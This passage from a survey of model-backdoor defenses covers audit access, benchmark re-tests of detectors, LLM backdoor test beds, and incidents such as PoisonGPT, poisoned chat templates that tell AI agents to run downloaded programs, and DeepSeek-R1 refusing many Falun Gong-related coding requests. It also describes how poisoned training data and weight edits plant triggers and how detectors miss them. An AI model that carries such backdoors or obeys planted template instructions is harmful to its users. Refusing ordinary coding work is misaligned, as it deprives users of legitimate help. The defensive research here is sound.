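Casper and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that query access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their argument covers dangerous behavior in general, including backdoors. Part of it rests on the two problems described earlier, that there are too many inputs to try and that outputs don't show why a model gave an answer. Gradients and activations help with both. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to fine-tune the model and check whether a little further training brings out abilities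 or behavior that ordinary prompts don't.

They would also give auditors information from outside the model, such as documentation, details of the training data and the developer's own test results. This is a separate request from access to the weights. The successful teams in the auditing game had both, so the game is evidence for granting the two together.

Developers have good reasons not to give auditors their weights and training data. The weights of a leading model cost a great deal to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its development. A copy on an auditor's computer would give someone another chance to steal them. Training data may contain personal information or reveal how the developer built the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can have "de facto white-box" access on the developer's own servers without receiving a copy. Auditors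 could also work at a secure site or accept legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but when the developer controls the equipment, auditors have to trust the developer to show them the right model, as they would with an API.

A narrower compromise is for the developer to share selected internal logs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose this for diffusion models, which create images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They expect service providers to withhold the weights as trade secrets, but to agree by contract to share the model's noise predictions, which it calculates anyway. For each step t, the auditor measures

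change(t) = average squared difference between the noise predictions at steps t and t − 1

In ordinary use, this number varies little between images at any given step. When a trigger steers the model toward the attacker's image, the number jumps at certain steps. The auditor learns the normal values from 500 clean samples, flags prompts that produce abnormal ones, and tells the provider which steps were affected so that the provider can retrain the model for those steps. Across five kinds of attack, Wang and colleagues report detection accuracy 11% higher on average than existing methods, with almost no extra computation.

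The arrangement suits a provider who has unknowingly built a service on a backdoored model and wants help finding the backdoor. It offers much less protection against a dishonest provider, who would supply both the logs and the clean samples and could alter either. Like other kinds of monitoring, it also misses any trigger that nobody uses. The measurement depends on how diffusion models produce images, so auditors of a language model would have to negotiate for different logs, such as activations or attention weights, before knowing which would reveal the backdoor.

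## Surveys and independent re-tests of published defenses

Contests such as TrojAI test only the detectors that teams choose to enter. For most published defenses, the main evidence is still an experiment by their inventors. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues examined the methods of such experiments in 183 papers, then reran 16 of the defenses.

### How researchers test their own defenses

For the review, Abad and colleagues collected 181 papers on backdoor defense published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. They added two from elsewhere, on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because later researchers often compare their methods with these. They reviewed every paper manually and recorded its datasets, models, attacks and assumptions.

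About 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. According to the paper's conclusion, 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that most defenses were tested on three datasets. Most researchers used networks from the ResNet family. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. The top five attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Few papers included clean-label attacks.

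About 58% of the surveyed papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This contradicts the claim in the survey's introduction that researchers "almost never" do so. The count doesn't measure how hard the researchers tried to beat their own defenses.

Many methods assume the defender has clean training data. Many also need extra models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Among defenses applied before training, the second most common requirement was poisoned data, which a defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't have.

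### Sixteen defenses rerun

For the reruns, Abad and colleagues chose defenses with working public code and tried to cover every major type. The 16 defenses they tested include spectral signatures, anti-backdoor learning, Neural Cleanse and SCALE-UP. They used five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. They also ran the defenses on unpoisoned data. The study took more than 3,000 runs and over 170 days of computing time.

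For most defenses they measured how often the attack still worked and how accurate the model remained, not how often the defense detected anything. The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy when 5% of the data was poisoned:

| Defense | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures (cleans the training data) | 79.6% / 55.0% | 97.7% / 15.5% |
| MetaSift (picks out a clean part of the training data) | 47.5% / 12.2% | 0.5% / 71.1% |
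| PDB (plants a protective backdoor during training) | 22.0% / 62.2% | Unfinished after 10 hours |
| NAD (retrains the finished model on clean images) | 20.5% / 61.8% | 50.0% / 0.1% |
| I-BAU (retrains the finished model to resist hostile inputs) | 25.9% / 38.6% | 4.4% / 1.7% |
| SCALE-UP (checks each input) | 78.0% / 61.2% | 87.1% / 19.0% |

With no defense, the attacks that worked on each dataset succeeded about 74% of the time on average. Models trained on clean data were about 80% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet. The 74% average isn't broken down by poisoning rate, so it is only a rough baseline, but spectral signatures and SCALE-UP don't seem to have helped much.

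Attack success alone can be misleading. I-BAU lowered attack success on ImageNet, but its accuracy there shows that it also ruined the model. NAD's accuracy of 0.1% is what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. SCALE-UP doesn't change the model, so its low accuracy on ImageNet presumably comes from rejecting clean images.

PDB did very well on MNIST, with accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10%, and fairly well on CIFAR-100, but it was too slow for ImageNet. MetaSift severely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, even when the data wasn't poisoned, but it was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet. A harder dataset therefore doesn't always make a defense worse, and a good result on one dataset is a poor guide to how a defense will do on another.

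Abad and colleagues also tested three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on ten backdoored models. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks on several network designs but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The paper describes no clean models in this test, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the detectors would raise.

Test results also depend partly on chance. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times per defense, clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

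Abad and colleagues report that performance fell substantially below published claims, but they don't put the old and new figures side by side, so the size of the fall for each defense is unclear. Part of the fall may come from their use of each defense's default settings throughout, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they could be. I think this is a fairer test of what a buyer would get from the public code than of the underlying idea.

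### Did some levels of access hold up better?

Abad and colleagues reran each defense under its developers' own assumptions. They say that their experiments don't follow one threat model, meaning one set of assumptions about what the attacker and defender can see and do. The reruns therefore can't show whether a difference between two defenses comes from access, clean data, or the method itself.

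The results show that access alone doesn't determine how well a defense works. Spectral signatures and MetaSift both work from the training data, but on ImageNet the backdoor still worked 97.7% of the time after spectral signatures was applied, compared with 0.5% after MetaSift.

### TrojanZoo: the same attacks, different failures

Researchers had built shared test beds well before this review. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected 8 attacks and 14 defenses for image classifiers. They tested model inspection and input monitoring against the same attacks, mainly on CIFAR-10, but left out methods that clean training data because they assumed the user receives a finished model.

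The table shows STRIP's detection rate at a false positive rate of 5% and the average outlier scores from Neural Cleanse and ABS. An outlier score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

| Attack | STRIP | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 7% | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| TrojanNN (patch designed around chosen neurons) | 13% | 2.69 | 4.16 |
| Reflection Backdoor (looks like a reflection) | 34% | 2.48 | 4.10 |
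| Targeted Backdoor (patch in random places) | 27% | 2.44 | 15.55 |
| Latent Backdoor (built to survive fine-tuning) | 91% | 2.12 | 2.88 |
| ESB (adds a module to the network) | 10% | 0.04 | – |
| ABE (built to avoid detection) | 7% | 2.67 | 8.45 |
| IMC (trigger and model designed together) | 99% | 1.66 | 3.15 |

In Pang and colleagues' tests, STRIP caught almost every IMC trigger but hardly any BadNets ones. Neural Cleanse gave BadNets its highest score and scored IMC below the threshold, so a defender with the weights and the live traffic would have good reason to use both. Neither detected ESB, though a buyer who compared the network's design with its specification could have found the extra module. ABS had the best scores, but the table doesn't list clean models' scores alongside them, so it doesn't show ABS's false positive rate.

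STRIP's 7% on BadNets contrasts sharply with the original paper, in which Gao and colleagues missed no triggered CIFAR-10 images at a stricter false positive rate. Pang and colleagues suggest that STRIP works when the trigger dominates the blended image, which depends on how the attacker made the trigger. They also found that an attacker who knew the defense could cut STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points.

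### How the mix of attacks changes a detection rate

These figures make it easy to see how much a detector's headline number depends on the test set. The reported rate is a weighted average:

reported rate = Σ (share of attack i in the test set) × (detection rate for attack i)

Suppose 90% of the triggered images come from IMC and 10% from BadNets. STRIP's reported detection rate is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.07 ≈ 90%

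With the shares swapped, it is

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.07 ≈ 16%

The detector and its 5% false positive rate are the same in both cases. An equal mix of all eight attacks gives 36%.

The mix of attacks can also change how monitors rank. NEO, another monitor in TrojanZoo, covers parts of an image and checks whether the label changes. It caught 29% of the triggers from each of these two attacks, so it scores 29% on either mix, far worse than STRIP on the first and clearly better on the second. Readers need the rate for each attack because they can't see this difference from the average alone.

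### BackdoorBench: the effect of the poisoning rate

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, built a larger test bed with 20 attacks and 32 defenses, and published 11,492 results for pairs of attack and defense. One of their main measures is

score = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a negative drop counts as zero. If a defense cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90%, it scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935. This measures whether the defense disabled the backdoor. It doesn't measure whether the defense could tell a backdoored model from a clean one, so even the results for Neural Cleanse are about repair.

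Whether data cleaning or model repair looks better can depend on the poisoning rate a study uses. Wu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. After data cleaning with spectral signatures or activation clustering, the backdoor usually worked better at higher poisoning rates, probably because the filters missed more of the poison. After repairs that retrain the model on clean images, including Neural Cleanse, attack success first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply. In the case they examined, heavy poisoning had left the model with a poorer fit to clean images, so retraining changed it more.

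Anti-backdoor learning was even more sensitive to the poisoning rate. Against one clean-label attack, it set aside 500 training images as suspicious. All 500 were clean at a poisoning rate of 5%, and all were poisoned at 10%.

Most defenses also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets, which fits the later results on full ImageNet. BackdoorBench's software includes STRIP and SCALE-UP, but its published analysis doesn't cover live monitoring. TrojanZoo leaves out data cleaning, so neither benchmark compares cleaning, inspection and monitoring on one set of attacks.

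### Test beds for language models

Shared tests for language models are newer and have concentrated on attacks. Reese and colleagues describe BackdoorLLM, one of the first, which covers poisoned data, altered weights, manipulated activations and attacks on a model's written reasoning. Its main findings are that such attacks generally work and that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) also benchmarks attacks. These results show how easily backdoors can be planted, but they don't measure how well they can be detected.

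In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues note that existing detectors are very accurate on standard benchmarks, and they vary how the backdoor is planted to test whether this accuracy holds up. There is reason to doubt that it does, since ICLScan did far worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues reran it than in its own paper.

### Why fair comparisons are hard

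Detection rates measured on the same attacks may still not be comparable, because one defense may be scored on models and another on inputs. For example, a scanner might catch 90% of backdoored models and a monitor 90% of triggered inputs. If the scanner misses a model, every triggered input to it goes undetected. The monitor misses one triggered input in ten on every model, so an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, assuming the misses are independent.

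Defenses also differ in how much clean data they need, which complicates comparison. The repair methods in BackdoorBench get 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. AEVA needs 400 images for the same dataset, and SCALE-UP can work with none. A benchmark that gives each method the amount it requires compares the methods' assumptions along with their quality, while one that gives every method the same images favors the methods that can use them.

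The choice of settings and thresholds can also make a method look better than it is. Wu and colleagues found that most defenses are sensitive to a few settings, and that for methods that remove neurons, one setting can strongly affect both attack success and accuracy. Researchers who know the backdoor can pick the best setting, an advantage a real defender lacks. Fixing the false positive rate in advance, as Pang and colleagues did for STRIP and NEO, removes part of this advantage.

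Of the 183 papers in the review, only about 5% report running time, so a buyer often can't tell whether a method is fast enough to use. Pang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse took about 1,800 seconds per model and STRIP about 0.18 seconds per image, so scanning one model with Neural Cleanse took as long as checking 10,000 images with STRIP. A service that handles a million images a day would need about 50 hours of computing a day to run STRIP on the same hardware.

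Most of these comparisons also cover only image classification. Abbasi and colleagues point out that a defense built for whole-image classifiers doesn't necessarily work for a model that locates objects, and that the field lacks standard benchmarks across such tasks.

*BackFed*, a benchmark for federated learning (in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data), reports errors in the official code of several attacks that made those attacks look more effective than they were. Any test of a defense that reused the code would have had the same errors.

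## Public models and real incidents

Benchmarks and contests measure how well detectors find backdoors that researchers planted, not how many backdoors exist in the models people download. Attackers regularly upload ordinary malware disguised as AI models, but there is much less evidence that they circulate backdoored weights. None of the cases below is a confirmed example of this, though such models may exist.

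### Backdoored weights in circulation

The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On the benchmark ToxiGen, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. The researchers uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, they warned on the model's page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but didn't mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers revealed what they had done.

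PoisonGPT is a borderline backdoor, because anyone could set off the payload by accident by asking about the moon landing. It shows that a tampered model can reach a public site and pass a benchmark, but not that the edit was hard to detect. Anyone who compared the upload with EleutherAI's original would have seen that some weights had changed.

In November 2026, Microsoft said it had not seen any attacker use the weight edits that Zeng and colleagues studied (Pogorelec; The Hacker News, *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored*, 2026). This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, because the edited models pass ordinary tests and a victim who never inspected the weights might not notice the attack. The statement also covers only this technique, not backdoors from poisoned data.

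Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator poisoned the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by putting malicious text in public code repositories, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. Jailbreaks often work on models that never saw them in training, so confirming the claim would require DeepSeek's training data or a copy of the model trained without those repositories.

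The most suspicious downloaded model comes from a scan in *CLIBE* (2024), which presents a backdoor detector for text classifiers. The detector changes a model's weights slightly so that a few ordinary texts get a chosen wrong label, then tests the changed model on other texts. If the model has a backdoor, the change tends to push those texts toward the same label too, all with similar confidence. The scan covered 49 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads a month, and the detector flagged three.

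They then used known types of trigger to test the three models. Two made few mistakes. The third, a BERT model that detects toxic messages, misclassified 96% of the texts that contained a trigger based on perplexity, or how predictable the wording is. People had downloaded this model more than 190,000 times in the previous month. The researchers reported the result to Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested discussing the model on its forum.

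The paper presents the backdoor as a hypothesis. A toxicity classifier might also fail on oddly worded messages because its training data contained none, and the failure would then be a natural weakness like those in TrojAI. Chance could account for the other two alarms. In several of the paper's laboratory tests, the false positive rate was between 0% and 7.5%, and at 5% a scan of 49 clean models would raise two or three alarms.

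*Watch the Weights* compared three popular chat models with their base models and looked for quirks that fine-tuning had introduced. Benign fine-tuning also introduces quirks, so an investigator still has to work out what each one does.

### Ordinary malware in model files

Most of the malicious "models" that security companies report contain malware rather than harmful weights. Microsoft drew this distinction in February 2026, when it announced the scanner described earlier. Malware runs code on the victim's computer, often as soon as someone loads the file. Antivirus software can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights because the backdoor contains no code.

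*Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a three-month scan of a copy of Hugging Face that the Chinese company Ant Group runs. The scan found 91 malicious models, all in file formats that can run code when opened. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog caught an AI agent uploading fake models that steal passwords and keys. One of the fake models had no weights.

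The largest scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two contained a Windows program for taking over a computer, stored in a part of the file that model software does not use. The other three had a rigged chat template, the short script that formats a conversation before it reaches the model. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added hidden instructions for an AI agent to download and run a program.

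To the user, a rigged template looks just like a backdoor in the weights, with a trigger and a payload. But a weight scanner would find nothing, while anyone who opened the template could read the trigger. The scan didn't look for backdoors in the weights, so five in 3.27 million is not an estimate of how common those are.

Hugging Face's checks may miss poisoned chat templates. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes uploading several test models with poisoned templates to the site and shows one that passed its security scan without a warning. Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's models by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, another distributor.

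### A trigger test on DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an outside test of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model. The security company asked the model to write code and added irrelevant details to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. For example, the prompt might say that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

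CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the prompt and ran each combination five times. That gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total. An AI judge scored the security of each answer. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without any added details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. With the Tibetan control system, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%. If each rate comes from 250 independent answers, the difference and its 95% margin of error are

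0.082 ± 1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.082 ± 0.074

so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. Taken alone, this result is weak, because about six of the 120 altered prompts would differ from the baseline by a "significant" amount through chance. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The better evidence is that related topics pointed the same way. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The judge's mistakes probably don't explain the effect, since a judge that errs equally often on both kinds of prompt would make a real difference look smaller.

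Political training affected the model's coding in another way. The model refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website or API can't have caused the refusals.

None of this shows that anyone intended the code to be insecure. These rates could come from a deliberate backdoor, a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, or an accidental association in the training data. CrowdStrike considers deliberate training unlikely and suggests that the model learned negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. The effect would also make a poor backdoor, because it changes the outcome in only about one answer in 12. Someone with the training data could check whether it pairs these topics with insecure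 code, but that wouldn't show who put the examples there or why.

Two other studies show how easily such tests can mislead. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of other, mostly Western models. The version hosted by Amazon's cloud service didn't show this difference, so a result for one host may not hold for another. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models for political bias. Bias seemed widespread with eight questions per model, even among non-Chinese models, but with 32 questions it was concentrated in models from Chinese developers.

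### False alarms across a whole hub

A site like Hugging Face can search millions of files for malware because a hidden program is fairly easy to confirm. Scanning weights would produce far more false alarms. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored, and uses the detector from Zeng and colleagues, which caught 91.4% of edited models and flagged 9.7% of clean ones:

- backdoored models flagged: 10 × 0.914 ≈ 9
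- clean models flagged: 9,990 × 0.097 ≈ 969

Only about one alarm in 107 would be correct. If a specialist needed a working day to investigate each alarm, finding the nine backdoored models would take nearly four years. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The number of backdoored models is an assumption. If the hub held just one, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

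A detector with no false alarms in testing may not do better. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged none of 13 clean models, which AI News reported as "zero false positives". If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹³. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

At 95% confidence, the false positive rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, which would mean roughly 2,000 false alarms on this hub. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would have to test 299 clean models without a false alarm, or about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

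The hub could run a second detector on the flagged models. If that detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the 969 false alarms would fall to about 48. But many detectors react to the same oddities, so their mistakes may overlap. The second detector also has to be able to clear a model. Tanveer's scanner never cleared one, and it labeled every clean model "suspicious".

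### Advice for developers, hubs and users

Developers have the most to check. In addition to the data filters and records described earlier, Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad examples to make sure the filters catch them. They also recommend testing the behavior and weights of every checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from pretraining to the final version. Regular tests help show when a problem entered, but an early checkpoint can pass because its backdoor doesn't work yet, as with the agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

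An attacker can still get past an imperfect filter by planting more documents. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that beating a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text would take about 250,000 documents, which is a lot for one person but not for a government. Developers who build on other people's work also have to check what they download. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code.

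Zeng and colleagues mainly advise hubs to compare each model with the base model its uploader declares. The edits they studied stand out clearly in this comparison. The comparison is less useful against a backdoor added by fine-tuning, and it can't be done for a model trained from scratch. Zeng and colleagues also want hubs to have AI agents audit the weights, and to show a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it.

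Users should prefer official releases and ask vendors what they changed. Zeng and colleagues warn that popularity is not evidence of safety, and the suspicious toxicity classifier, with its 190,000 monthly downloads, is a good example. Microsoft's guidance from November 2026, as Pogorelec describes it, focuses on limiting the damage an agent can do:

- Give the agent only the permissions it needs.
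- Run the code it writes in an isolated environment and restrict its network access.
- Require a person to approve commands with serious consequences.

Zeng and colleagues add that users should log the agent's commands, file changes and network connections.

These measures help even if nobody detects the backdoor. For example, if the payload is a command that downloads a malicious program, an agent without access to the attacker's server can't carry it out. The measures do much less against a model that quietly writes insecure code, because the user wants that code and will probably run it elsewhere, so someone has to review it.

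### What a signature proves

As described earlier, digital signatures can help attackers build triggers that nobody else can find, but developers can also use them to protect a model. A developer computes a hash of the finished model file and signs it with a secret key. A user with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is exactly the one the key's owner signed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints so that nobody can secretly swap in another model.

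Checking for a signature from EleutherAI's key would have exposed PoisonGPT. But "EleuterAI" could have signed the same file with its own key, and that signature would also have been valid, so users need a reliable way to know whose key they are checking.

A valid signature also doesn't mean a model has no backdoor. If the training data was poisoned, the developer will sign a backdoored model without knowing it. The Hacker News notes that an insider, or an attacker with a stolen account, could edit the weights before release, and the developer might then sign the edited file. A signature that covers only the weights wouldn't reveal a malicious chat template.

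Hashes can help defenders find other copies of a file they already know is bad. KIberblick identified the malicious model on Ollama this way, without downloading it. But changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, so this works only on exact copies.

A signature on the finished file also doesn't tie the weights to particular training data. The proof-of-training-data schemes described earlier try to do this. Huynh and Hardouin argued for this kind of proof, but they had a commercial interest in it because their company was developing a product for it.

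An API customer has no model file to check, but the provider can regularly compare the running model with the approved copy. Banerjee and Aarne suggest building this check into the hardware, where it would be harder to fake.
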